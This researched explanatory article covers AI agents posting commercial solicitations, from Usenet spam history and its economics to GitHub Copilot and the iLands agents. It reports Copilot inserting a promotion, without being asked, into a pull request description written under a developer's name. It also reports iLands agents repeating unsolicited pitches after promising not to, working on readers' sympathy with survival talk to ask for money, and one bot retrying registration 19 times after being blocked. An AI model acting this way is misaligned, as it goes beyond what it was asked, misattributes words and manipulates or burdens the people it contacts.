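# Commercial solicitation by AI agents in shared conversations

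## Spam, AI agents and shared conversations

Commercial solicitation by AI agents occurs when the agents promote products, offer services or ask for payment in places where people and other programs exchange messages. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending messages or calling other software, with little human review of each one. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is whoever runs it. The two can be different, as when a shopkeeper is the principal of an agent that a software company operates.

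A shared conversation is an exchange that several participants, human or AI, read and write in, such as a group chat, a forum thread or a code review, where programmers comment on each other's proposed changes. A commercial solicitation is a message, or part of one, that promotes a product or service or asks for payment. An agent that answers a question properly but puts an advertisement in the last line is therefore still soliciting.

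An unsolicited message is one that the recipient didn't ask for or agree to receive. Many of these messages sell nothing, and recipients have agreed to many commercial messages, such as a shop's newsletter to its subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison described an email that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent to The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills to researchers. Somebody had to open the email, although it wasn't selling anything. In it, the agent thanked the staff for their open training materials and told them that no reply was needed.

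Spam means unsolicited messages sent in volume, usually for gain. The economists Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) attributed the shortage of systematic analysis of spam to its many competing definitions. They treated commercial spam that is neither deceptive nor malicious as a kind of advertising, which some recipients want. If volume is part of the definition, one sales email to a stranger is an unsolicited commercial solicitation, but ten thousand of them are spam. That line is easy to cross with AI agents, because a principal can have one email sent or ten thousand with nearly the same instruction.

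Much of the useful evidence comes from outside shared conversations. Agents have only recently begun to post in forums and code reviews, whereas researchers have studied email spam for decades and have counted the sales it produces. One-to-one chat is also easier to experiment on, because a researcher can vary what a chatbot says to one person and keep everything else the same. Findings from these settings apply fairly well to the sender's motives in shared conversations. They apply less well to the harm, because a forum post takes up the time of everyone who reads the thread, not just one person's as an email does.

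### Four ways a sales message gets in

An agent that someone invited into a conversation can add promotion itself. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, put promotional tips into developers' pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Blocking strangers doesn't prevent this, because the promotion comes from an agent whose help people wanted.

An agent can also contact someone uninvited, which is the case closest to ordinary spam. Two agents from a service called iLands, for example, emailed the maker of DB Pro, a database program, to offer research and marketing help. Both agents volunteered that they were AI. Disclosing this is separate from disclosing that somebody has paid for the content, and a sender can easily do either without the other.

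In other cases, the promotion reaches the agent through a tool. Agents look things up with external tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling tools and receiving their results. Some MCP servers return paid advertisements along with the data. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef and Montazer, 2026) found advertisements on 0.57% of 101,363 open MCP endpoints, so the practice is still rare. The user may never have heard of the server, and the model's reply may leave out the advertisement or any label identifying it as one.

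Finally, the company that owns a chatbot can sell space in or beside its answers, much as search engines sell places beside their results. The user chose the chatbot and the advertiser paid for the space, so both have a relationship with the company. A user who dislikes the arrangement can complain to the company or stop using the chatbot.

These routes can overlap. For example, an invited agent may receive an advertisement from a tool and post it in a thread whose other readers invited neither the agent nor the tool. It therefore helps to ask in each case who sent the message, who asked for it, who bore the burden and what stopped it.

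### The green card postings of 1994

All of those questions came up on Usenet well before AI agents existed. Usenet was a worldwide collection of discussion forums, called newsgroups, with no central owner. Users read and posted to them through their local internet provider. On April 12, 1994, two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, used a short program to advertise their help with the US "green card lottery", a draw for the right to live and work in the country. They charged $95 a person or $145 a couple to fill in the forms, although the lottery was free to enter.

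According to the journalist K.K. Campbell, whose interview with Siegel ran in Computer underground Digest's *Cu Digest, #6.89* (1994), the advertisement reached almost 6,000 newsgroups in under 90 minutes. About 9,000 newsgroups existed at the time. A system administrator had already spread a religious tract across Usenet that January, but the lawyers' advertisement made spam famous. They posted a separate copy to each group, so people who followed twenty groups saw the advertisement twenty times. If they had "cross-posted" a single message to many groups, a reader's software would have shown it once and then marked it as read.

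Nobody had asked for the postings, yet readers and providers around the world paid to carry, store and delete them. The lawyers paid only $30 a month for their account, which comes to half a cent per newsgroup. Campbell compared the postings to unsolicited fax advertisements, which use up the recipient's paper and ink. The postings also drew so many complaints that computers at the lawyers' provider, Internet Direct, crashed at least 15 times before its administrator stopped counting.

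Internet Direct closed the account. Canter and Siegel threatened to sue for $250,000 unless they got it back, but nothing came of it. Another provider, Netcom, cancelled Canter's service in May after he boasted that he would do it again. Netcom cited abuse of its system resources and his disregard for Usenet's codes of behaviour in its announcement, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reprints. Closing accounts slowed the pair down but didn't stop them, because they could always find another provider. In June they advertised in about 1,000 more newsgroups.

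This time a Norwegian programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, had already written software to remove the lawyers' postings. Usenet let authors withdraw their own articles by sending a "cancel message", and his program sent these messages for the lawyers' advertisements, which disappeared within minutes. Such programs were called cancelbots. The lawyer Eric Schlachter explained in *War of the Cancelbots!* that they forge the original poster's identity, so that the cancellation seems to come from the author. A person still had to start the process. Cancelbots worked because Usenet did not check who had sent a message, a weakness that had also helped the spammers.

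Others took up the method, including an anonymous volunteer known as CancelMoose, who removed an advertisement for a book that its promoter had posted to 150 newsgroups in December 1994. Defenders of these cancellations insisted that they acted only on the number of copies, never on the content. Mike Godwin, chief lawyer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the same distinction. He told Campbell that he would defend Siegel's right to post even a clearly offensive message to a single newsgroup, but he opposed one user overusing a commons so much that it became worthless to everybody. Siegel answered that a free speech group with the courage of its convictions would be on her side.

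Godwin's distinction is sound, but the software didn't enforce it. In late 1994, messages critical of the Church of Scientology began to disappear from the newsgroup that discussed it, and critics blamed the church. The Independent's *Censor war looms over invasion of cyberspace* reported that the problem was growing as more users learned how to delete other people's messages. Even so, Techdirt credits Gulbrandsen's tool with helping to establish the early norm that blocking and removing spam was acceptable.

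Siegel said that the postings had brought in more than $100,000, which would have required about 1,050 individual clients at $95 each. Campbell found nobody who took the figure seriously. The exact amount hardly matters to why they posted, since one client's fee covered three months of internet access.

### When a message pays

The lawyers' reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that a message leads to a sale, *v* the profit on that sale before the cost of sending, and *c* the cost of sending one more message. The sender gains when

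*p* × *v* > *c*

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, state this rule and illustrate it with paper mail. At the low end of their estimates, a million mailed advertisements cost $250,000 and draw about 21,500 responses. At roughly $12 per response, a company has good reason to choose its addresses carefully. With email, *c* is so small that a campaign can be profitable even when almost nobody buys, and the sender profits most by sending as much as possible.

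The same researchers were the first to measure how few people buy. Sending spam themselves would have been unethical, so they infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked home computers that was already sending it. Storm's controllers sent orders to the hijacked machines through intermediate computers. The researchers ran eight of these intermediates and altered the orders passing through them so that links in the emails led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. This did not increase the amount of spam Storm sent. When a visitor to the copy pressed "Checkout", the site returned an error and the researchers counted a sale.

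"Spamalytics" tracked 347.6 million pharmacy spam emails over 26 days. Receiving mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

At those rates, a million emails brought in about $7.86. The researchers assumed that the spammer would split this with the pharmacy, leaving the spammer around $4. The going price for sending a million spam emails was a little under $80, so anyone who hired Storm at that price would have lost about 95 cents of every dollar. Yet Storm went on sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues concluded that its operators were probably sending the spam for their own profit, in which case the main cost was the labour of two or three good programmers. They estimated that the whole network could make $3.5 million a year in sales,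 before the split, if it ran continuously.

Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, a click on "Checkout" does not confirm payment, and the researchers cautioned strongly against using their conversion rate to justify assumptions about anything else. The study is better evidence of how the spam business works than of any particular value of *p*. Margins were thin, which the researchers thought made spammers vulnerable to new defences. Small changes in *c* or in the share of messages that get through could determine whether a campaign was worth running.

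The inequality leaves out the recipients' time. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. For each dollar that spam earned, it cost other people about $100. If anything, this ratio is too low, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue, and revenue is larger than profit. However, the cost estimate depends on how one values lost time, and other writers have put it at $50 billion.

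### A one-cent email from an agent

Suppose an agent spends $0.01 on computing to find a stranger's address, read the stranger's website and send an email offering a $25 service. If the agent can do the work at negligible cost, each sale yields $25 in profit, and the sender breaks even at one sale in 2,500 emails (*p* = 0.01 ÷ 25 = 0.0004).

If each recipient takes ten seconds to open the email, see what it is and delete it, and their time is worth $30 an hour, each email takes up about 8.3 cents' worth of time, eight times what it cost to send. At the break-even point, the sender has spent $25 to earn $25, and the 2,500 recipients have together used almost seven hours, worth $208.

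If one email in 1,000 led to a sale, the sender would spend $10 per sale, clear $15 and presumably carry on, while readers would lose time worth $83. To cover the readers' time as well, *p* × $25 would have to exceed 9.3 cents, which means one sale in about 268 emails. Between one in 2,500 and one in 268, sending is profitable but does more harm than the sender gains. Chiao and MacKie-Mason emphasize that buyers may benefit too. If each buyer would have paid $40 for the $25 service, the threshold falls to about one in 429. Between one in 2,500 and one in 429, the sender would still profit while everyone taken together would lose. A refundable deposit, which the sender would forfeit if the recipient did not want the message, is one way to make the sender account for the roughly eight cents' worth of reader time that each email takes.

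The table applies the same $25 profit and ten seconds to other ways of sending. The direct mail and bulk email costs come from Kanich and colleagues. The handwritten email cost is based on an assumed five minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour.

| Way of sending | Cost per message | Messages per sale at break-even | Reading time if people open them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email that a person writes individually | $2.50 | 10 | under 2 minutes |
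| Direct mail, low estimate | $0.25 | 100 | 17 minutes |
| Email that an agent writes individually | $0.01 | 2,500 | 7 hours |
| Identical bulk email, at $80 per million | $0.00008 | 312,500 | 868 hours |

The last figure greatly overstates the harm of bulk email, because filters catch most of it before people open it. In the Storm study, fewer than 70 of every million pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, though that result comes from a single campaign over a few weeks.

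### What cheap personal writing changes

Senders used to choose between writing to people individually and sending everybody the same text. Individual emails were more likely to be read but took hours to write, while mass emails cost almost nothing but were mostly caught by filters. Spending five minutes on an email was worthwhile only if at least one in ten led to a sale, so the sender had to believe that the recipient might well be interested. Recipients could therefore take a well-informed email as a sign that the sender had thought about them, but an agent can now write one for a cent.

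The writer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, noted a sharp increase in emails of this type. He inferred that the instruction behind them was to find 500 writers, bloggers and YouTubers, write each a customised email about a new project, and send it from the principal's own account. The emails were carefully written to connect the project to the recipient's work, often to obscure parts of it. Some of the projects were roughly commercial and others looked like hobbies. Sloan doesn't object to emailing strangers, as long as the email is either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal, but he complains that false attention makes it harder for sincere people to be heard.

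The arithmetic supports him. If recipients grow suspicious and answer fewer emails, *p* falls for all senders at once. People who write by hand stop first, because they have to give up when *p* drops below one in ten, while an agent's principal can continue until it reaches one in 2,500.

Sloan reports on one inbox. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a broader study by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks, who estimated that AI generated 51% of spam emails in April 2025. Most of these emails relied on old tactics such as urgency and pressure. The senders used AI mainly to remove typing errors and improve the grammar, which, according to the lead researcher, Wei Hao, made spam harder to detect and potentially more convincing. Sloan's emails, a year later, look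 like a different practice, in which the agent also chooses the recipients and studies them.

That practice gets around several of the older defences. Many mail servers refuse messages from addresses known for spam, and 81% of the Storm machines that reported back to the researchers appeared on one such blacklist. An agent that writes from its principal's ordinary account has no such record at first. Other filters look for repeated text. Storm's operators tried to defeat them by shuffling words within a template, whereas an agent writes each message afresh. The Usenet rule of counting copies and ignoring content is also hard to apply when no two messages match.

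Whether agent-written emails are profitable depends on *p*, and the Storm rate is no guide to it. Storm's total includes all the emails that servers refused and filters discarded, and its operators knew nothing about the people they wrote to. One sale in 2,500 would be about 5,000 times Storm's rate, but it may still be achievable. Better personalisation can also waste more of readers' time. An email that mentions somebody's own work may hold that person's attention for thirty seconds instead of ten before its purpose becomes clear. The lost time is then worth 25 cents, while the sender still spends one cent.

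The gap is much wider in a shared conversation. Suppose the agent posts its one-cent offer in forum threads that each have 1,000 readers, and one posting in 2,500 leads to a sale. The sender breaks even as before, but the readers, at ten seconds each, spend more than 6,900 hours for each sale. An advantage of a thread over an inbox is that a moderator can delete the offer early and spare everyone who would have read it later. Gulbrandsen's program did the same on Usenet for as long as he could tell which messages to cancel.

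## Promotional tips that GitHub Copilot added to developers' pull requests

A pull request is a shared conversation about a piece of code. On GitHub, the Microsoft website where many software projects keep their code, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request with the edits, a title and a description. Colleagues read the description, comment on the edits and decide whether to merge them into the project. The description appears under the developer's name and is usually the first thing reviewers read. GitHub's *Deprecating Copilot text completion for pull request descriptions* (2025) argues that better summaries help reviewers understand a change's scope and purpose more quickly. In a public project, anyone on the internet can also read the page, which stays up long after the merge.

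### A corrected typo and an extra sentence

In March 2026, a colleague of Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, asked Copilot to correct a typo in one of Manson's pull requests. Copilot corrected the typo but also edited Manson's description of the pull request, adding a lightning-bolt emoji and an invitation to "quickly spin up Copilot coding agent tasks" from a Mac or Windows computer with Raycast. Raycast is a free program for finding and opening apps, made by a company outside Microsoft. Manson published a screenshot on March 30. Windows Latest (2026) quoted his comment that he had known something like this would happen eventually but hadn't expected it so soon.

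According to TechSpot, he told The Register that he had at first considered whether the cause was corrupted training data, an experiment in prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an AI will read) or a marketing stunt by Raycast.

On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, some commenters in pavo-etc's thread *Copilot edited an ad into my PR* also suspected Raycast at first. They thought its extension for giving Copilot tasks had added the sentence. One of them pointed out that the text also appeared on GitLab, a rival of GitHub. Another commenter then noticed that the GitLab example had been imported, presumably from GitHub.

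The page source suggested that GitHub had added the Raycast sentence. Developers write pull request descriptions in Markdown, a plain-text format that can include comments that browsers don't display. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub* excerpts an article from the technology site Neowin, which reported that the hidden comment "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS" appeared just before the sentence. Commenters who followed the link on the word "Raycast" reached GitHub's own instructions for using Copilot from Raycast. The wording was also the same in thousands of pull requests, so the agent's software probably took it from a fixed list rather than having the language model write it.

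### How the tip reached a description that a person wrote

Copilot's coding agent works on code in the background and then asks a person to review the result. GitHub released it in May 2025, and from about that time tips appeared in the pull requests it opened. In October 2025, GitHub began letting developers call the agent into pull requests that people had written. When someone mentioned Copilot in a comment, the agent put its changes in a second pull request stacked on the first. GitHub assured developers in *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025) that the original would "remain untouched" until they merged the agent's version.

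GitHub dropped that separation on March 24, 2026, six days before Manson's post. It announced in *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) that Copilot would now make its changes in the existing pull request. The announcement covered failing tests, reviewers' comments and "any other changes", but did not mention descriptions or tips.

Part of the agent's software probably added a tip to whichever pull request the agent was working on. Until late March, that was always one the agent had opened. After that, it could also be one a person had written, and the software probably kept adding tips.

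### Eleven thousand or 1.5 million

According to heise's *Advertisement or tip?*, searches of GitHub found about 11,000 pull requests containing the Raycast sentence and about 1.5 million containing a tip of some kind. Other tips recommended starting Copilot tasks from the chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams, from project-planning tools such as Jira, or from various code editors. Some news reports confused the two figures. For example, Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) gives 11,000 as the number of pull requests containing the hidden marker, which makes the practice look less than a hundredth of its actual size.

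The Raycast tip must also be newer than the marker, because it mentions Windows as well as macOS. When GitHub launched the extension in August 2025, its *Start and track Copilot coding agent tasks from Raycast* (2025) described Raycast as a program for macOS only.

Neither number measures how often Copilot added tips to pull requests that people had written, as it did to Manson's. In pavo-etc's thread, the commenter oefrha objected that the 1.5 million were pull requests that Copilot itself had created, and that people who use that feature know what they are getting. The objection probably holds for nearly all of them, because Copilot had been able to edit people's own pull requests for less than a week. Some of the 11,000 were presumably Copilot's own too. TechRadar's *'This is horrific'* counts all 11,000 as advertisements that Copilot inserted without users' awareness or consent. A text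 search can't establish that, because it doesn't separate the descriptions that people wrote from those that Copilot wrote.

### A wrong decision or a programming error

GitHub withdrew the tips on the day of Manson's post. Tim Rogers, a product manager for Copilot, wrote on Hacker News that his team had been including them in the agent's pull requests to help developers learn new ways to use it, and that this "was the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, wrote on X that the tips had been acceptable in pull requests Copilot created, but that the behaviour became "icky" once people could call Copilot into any pull request.

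By the next day the company's tone had changed. Woodward told reporters that GitHub "does not and does not plan to include advertisements" and attributed the incident to a "programming logic issue" that had made a tip surface "in the wrong context". An update on Slashdot similarly narrows Rogers's admission to regret that Copilot changed people's pull requests without their knowledge, but in the words heise quotes, he was talking about the tips in general.

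GitHub had deliberately put tips in pull requests for about ten months, so an error can explain where the sentence appeared but not why GitHub had written it. Windows Central also concluded that the tips were deliberate, because Woodward said GitHub had "disabled product tips entirely" and a team can only switch off a feature that it knows about. Some commenters went further and dismissed the error as an excuse, arguing that companies claim a "mistake" whenever the outrage is greater than they expected. The dates favour GitHub on whether the placement was an error, since the change of March 24 would have moved the tips into people's descriptions even if nobody had intended it.

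Raycast denied any involvement in the tips. One of its employees wrote in pavo-etc's thread that the company had learned of them there, and Notebookcheck's *More than 11,000 GitHub projects affected* reports that the Raycast team ruled out any co-marketing partnership with Microsoft. GitHub and Raycast do work together, though. Messina described the extension as a collaboration in *Create and track GitHub Copilot coding agent tasks, all within Raycast*, and GitHub's *Monitor Copilot coding agent logs live in Raycast* (2026) promoted the extension's latest function ten days before Manson's post. None of these reports found evidence of a payment, and GitHub had a reason to recommend Raycast without one, because each company gains when its customers use the other's product.

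### Whether an unpaid promotion is an advertisement

A promotion can be an advertisement even if no third party pays for it. One commenter on Hacker News proposed calling a promotion a tip unless a third party pays for it, but another replied that Microsoft's promotion of its own Microsoft 365 in the Windows Start menu is plainly an advertisement. The same reasoning applies to GitHub, which controlled the space in the pull requests and sold the product it promoted there. The agent comes only with paid Copilot plans, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot cloud agent from Raycast*.

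The word "tip" is still partly fair. Raycast is free, the link led to instructions rather than a checkout page, and a developer who had just used the agent might have been glad to learn another way to start it. Plenty of software shows hints like this to the person using it, but this one went to everyone who opened the pull request, including people without a Copilot plan, who could not have followed the advice unless they bought one. GitHub could have shown it to Manson's colleague alone, in its own interface, as one commenter suggested.

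The sentence can be called an advertisement because it recommended a commercial product, had nothing to do with the typo and benefited the company that inserted it. Most people who answered an early Windows Central poll also considered the tips advertisements, but this is weaker evidence because the sample was small and readers of an article about unwanted advertising were unlikely to be neutral.

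Payment matters for other reasons. If Raycast had paid, it would have shared the responsibility, and there would have been a sponsor to disclose to readers. Payment can also affect legal duties to label advertising.

### Words under another person's name

The tips took up very little of anyone's time. If each of the 11,000 Raycast sentences had three readers who spent two seconds on it, the readers lost about 18 hours in total. On the same assumptions, all 1.5 million tips took 2,500 hours, worth $75,000 at $30 an hour. That loss is real, but each person's share was too small to explain the anger.

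Misattribution explains more of the reaction. A commenter in pavo-etc's thread described the sentence as an "unsolicited advertisement impersonating the developer". Several others compared it to "Sent from my iPhone", which the phone adds to a draft email, where the sender can delete it before sending. Copilot, responding to somebody else's request, added its sentence to a description that Manson had already published. The only label was the hidden marker, which did not appear on the page. By contrast, the iLands agents that wrote to the maker of DB Pro volunteered that they were AI.

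Readers who thought Manson had written the sentence would have taken it as a colleague's recommendation, and they might have thought less of him for putting an advertisement in a work document. This annoyed Manson, but it could embarrass a contractor whose client reads the pull requests. The risk was smaller because Copilot could not yet edit pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a project that outsiders usually work in when they contribute to open-source software. Most of the people whose descriptions it edited were therefore probably working with colleagues who knew them.

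When one person called Copilot, everyone who opened the page saw the promotion. GitHub had already limited who could instruct the agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that Copilot would act on comments in its own pull requests only if the commenter had "write access", meaning permission to change the project's code, and mentioned Copilot by name. This rule protects a project from strangers' instructions, but it doesn't protect reviewers from content the agent adds without instruction.

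In *Microsoft Copilot Was Injecting Ads Into GitHub Pulls Requests And Merges*, Hellstrom (2026) objected less to the advertisement than to Microsoft altering developers' text without warning, and asked what would stop it from adding things to their code. The comparison with code is a little unfair to GitHub, because reviewers see each changed line of code before they merge it. But descriptions have no such check, so his complaint about silent editing is a good one. Manson's colleague presumably had permission to edit the description and let Copilot use that permission to fix a typo, but Copilot used it to add a sentence that neither Manson nor the colleague wanted.

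GitHub announced the change only in a short post on its product blog, and developers who remembered the October 2025 assurance had six days to learn that it no longer held. Whoever called Copilot could still ask it to open a separate pull request, as under the old arrangement, but the author of the description might not know about that choice until the edit appeared.

### After the withdrawal

GitHub removed the tips from all new pull requests, including those that Copilot opens. Its statements concern only the tips, so Copilot kept its ability to change pull requests that people had written. Woodward spoke of removing tips "moving forward" and didn't mention deleting existing ones. GitHub withdrew the tips quickly because it ran both the agent and the website. On Usenet, volunteers had to cancel each copy of the green card postings separately.

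In June 2026, GitHub also changed how it credits Copilot's work in automatic release notes, which list the pull requests that went into a new version of a program. The notes had named only Copilot as the author of pull requests it opened, but they now name the developer who asked for the work, "with" Copilot (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026).

A similar dispute had meanwhile broken out over VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. On April 16, a Microsoft team changed a default setting so that the editor added "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to developers' commits, the saved sets of changes in a project's history. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the line appeared even when Copilot had not helped and when the developer had switched off the editor's AI features. Microsoft had left the change out of the release notes, according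 to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, and the editor added the line only after the developer had finished the commit, so the developer could not delete it beforehand. Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised, and the team turned the setting off again.

A credit line is not a sales message, although some developers regard it as free advertising. It can also be useful. The user pavo-etc called such lines a net positive because they show that a language model was involved. A false credit line is worse than none because it misleads readers about who did the work. One developer feared the Copilot line would make it look as if he used AI tools his employer had not approved.

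Cursor, another company's code editor with an AI agent, adds the line "Made with Cursor" to pull request descriptions. In *attributePRsToAgent*, an undated report on Cursor's forum, a user complains that the line kept appearing after he had switched it off. A staff member replied that the software seemed to be bypassing the setting, and asked him to try again through the settings menu before treating it as a bug. Another user objected that such a setting is hard to trust if people have to know which part of the program created a pull request to tell whether the setting will apply.

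## The iLands agents that emailed strangers for paid work

iLands is an app and website where people create AI agents that keep a name, a memory and a public profile from one day to the next. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, who has worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, calls it a shared world for agents and humans. The agents aren't confined to it, though. According to Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, the documentation allows them to have their own email addresses, search the public web and contact people, as long as their permissions cover it.

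In a post on X that was circulating by September 10, 2026, Tang said there were more than 27,000 agents. Six days later the service displayed more than 70,000 active agents, according to *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026). Either the network was growing very fast or the two figures measure different things. By then, journalists, lawyers and academics had been receiving sales emails from iLands agents for weeks.

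### What one sale buys

Each agent has a balance of tokens. On iLands, a token is a unit of payment for computing, not a fragment of text processed by a language model, as in most writing about AI. Tang prices 1,000 tokens at roughly $1. An agent spends tokens whenever it thinks, replies or makes something, and the average is about 230 a day, or 23 cents. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, so at that rate one that earned nothing would last between 13 and 43 days.

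A sale lets an agent run for much longer. The agents have asked for prices from $2.50 for a game adventure to about $25 for research, and the table shows how much running time these prices buy if iLands takes no commission.

| Balance or sale | Tokens | Days of running at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest starting balance | 3,000 | 13 |
| Largest starting balance | 10,000 | 43 |
| Game adventure at $2.50 | 2,500 | 11 |
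| Research at $20 | 20,000 | 87 |
| Research at $25 | 25,000 | 109 |

At one cent per email, a $25 sale would also pay for 2,500 more emails.

Agents can sell to each other inside iLands, but those sales only move tokens between balances. The money for the network's computing has to come from users, the company or strangers. At 23 cents a day each, 27,000 agents cost about $6,200 a day, and covering that would take roughly 250 sales of $25 a day. Tang wrote that iLands was paying much of this itself. Each sale to a stranger would therefore reduce what the company, or the user who created the agent, has to pay.

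The emails make running out of tokens sound more final than it is. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent called Yun, which described looking for work as "a survival mechanic" because every action drained its budget. Yun had received no orders in 26 days. Its profile picture appeared to show a child, and Tangermann took this as an attempt to make readers feel that they would be unplugging one. But Tang says that an agent with a zero balance enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover, and only 173 of the 27,000 agents were in that state. Since the smallest starting balance lasts less than two weeks, most agents must have been new, earning tokens, or getting them from somebody.

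An agent can email strangers for paid work without caring whether it survives. The software only has to give the model a falling balance, an email account and the information that paid work raises the balance.

### What the emails offered

Ernie Smith, a freelance journalist who runs the website Tedium, received one of the more elaborate pitches. An agent calling itself Leo Ashford told him that his site's error page repeated the myth that the number 404 came from a room at the CERN physics laboratory, and said that correcting such things was its job. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith counted more than a dozen of these messages in three days, most offering to do his research for around $25. He found this tiresome, and also insulting because he sells research and writing himself and needs the work.

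The iLands agent favour_ilands later disputed Smith's figures in a post on the programmers' site DEV, *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*. The agent accepted that the emails were real but objected that Smith had given three different counts: half a dozen in two days, over a dozen in three days, and several in three hours. The counts don't conflict, because the total rose while Smith was writing. He had counted at least six by September 10. The next morning, Smith (2026) posted that four more had come in the past three hours.

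Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, studies whether AI systems could be conscious. He told Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. A few only asked him questions, but most asked for money, either as a donation or in return for work.

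The agents emailed Koebler an odd assortment of pitches. One would check an article's facts for $20, and another had found small errors in out-of-print maps. A third claimed to be watching city surveillance cameras exposed on the internet and offered, for a fee, to describe what happened. Others offered to explain what an AI agent is, or sent tips about the agents' own lack of customers. Tangermann, who received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks, saw no reason to buy articles from an agent when ChatGPT would write them for free.

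*An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single agent. On September 11, an agent named Valdris asked Rascal, a news site about tabletop games, to announce its five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure, priced at 2,500 tokens ($2.50). Codega found that the adventure had no statistics for its monsters and never described the magic mushrooms that players were supposed to pick. At $30 an hour, five minutes of a reader's time is worth $2.50, so the time Rascal spent considering the offer was worth more than Valdris could have earned from selling a copy.

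Valdris kept a public log. The day after writing to Rascal, it read that another site, EN World, did not accept AI-generated work, and it didn't email them. Three days later it looked up contact details for three more outlets. Someone at Rascal, unaware that they were writing to an AI, replied with the site's policy against AI, and Valdris recorded that Rascal had said no.

Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who works on AI, gave a paid commission to an agent named Pip after it emailed him. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* features this on the homepage as the result of "one careful email". The odds of success are hard to judge from one commission without knowing how many emails went out to win it. Shevlin was also an unusually promising prospect. In February, an agent with no reported connection to iLands had already written to him about one of his papers, according to Fast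 Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*.

### How polite emails add up

Many of these messages would seem polite if they came alone. An agent called Christopher wrote to Kgomo about Caveat, Kgomo's self-hosted publishing tool. Christopher argued that Caveat's real rivals were Ghost and Buttondown rather than Substack, and offered a short memo about this. It disclosed that it was AI and added that "no is a complete answer". Two agents wrote to the maker of DB Pro. One, Razzlo, was from iLands, and the other did marketing for a company called Organ. Razzlo had found a comment about DB Pro in a Hacker News thread of more than a thousand comments. It offered a $20 research brief within 48 hours and promised "no follow-up spam".

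A promise like Razzlo's limits how often one agent writes to a person, but not how many agents write to that person. If Sebo's 40 emails came from 40 different agents, only one in 675 of the 27,000 agents wrote to him, and each could have kept a promise never to write again. The emails would have cost their senders about 40 cents at a cent apiece. At thirty seconds each, they would have taken Sebo 20 minutes, worth $10 at $30 an hour.

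The agents probably also choose the same people. An agent looking for someone sympathetic to a program short of computing time will find the few academics who write about AI welfare, and Sebo is one of the best known. An agent pitching a story will find the journalists who cover AI. Careful targeting should spare people who aren't interested, but it concentrates the emails on a small group. If every agent picked its recipients at random from everyone with a published address, hardly anyone would get more than one email.

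The agents also didn't share refusals with one another. Valdris noted Rascal's answer in its own memory, but the next agent to come across Rascal would have had to ask again unless it had read Valdris's log. Antipov reports that some agents promised not to write again unless they got a reply, then repeated their offers anyway. When administrators of servers on the social network Mastodon blocked automated attempts to open accounts, agents wrote to them personally to ask for admission. One bot tried to register 19 times.

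Kgomo has to think about a plausible criticism of his project before he can dismiss it. Each such email may deserve a moment of his attention, but he can't attend to all of them. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, JayJay worries about the forums where agents find their leads. He couldn't fault Razzlo's targeting, but he expects people to share less about their work if any useful detail can bring a sales email.

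Whether this is spam depends on who counts as the sender. Spam has to be sent in volume, and Kgomo points out that a recipient can't tell from one tailored email how many others went out. The few dozen emails Sebo received are individual letters if each agent counts as a separate sender, but bulk email if iLands does. iLands is the better choice here because it provides the addresses, sets the token price, and is the only party in a position to see that 40 of its agents are writing to the same professor.

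### Tang's reply and what iLands did next

Tang apologised to Sebo on X. He wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but that the burden on recipients was "just as real". iLands had added a way to unsubscribe and was still reviewing limits on how fast agents could send emails, controls to make them stop contacting someone, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would keep several agents from emailing the same person. favour_ilands quotes another passage in which Tang called agent autonomy "no excuse" for burdening someone's inbox.

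The claim that nobody at iLands ordered the emails is believable, because a central sales campaign is a poor explanation for such varied offers, many of them unlikely to sell. But iLands didn't need to give an order, because it had already given the agents a running cost, an email address and permission to look for customers. The claim about human orchestration is less certain. Codega thinks that Maltrix, the user who created Valdris, probably told it to make a product and market it. If so, a person did ask for sales, although not for that email to Rascal.

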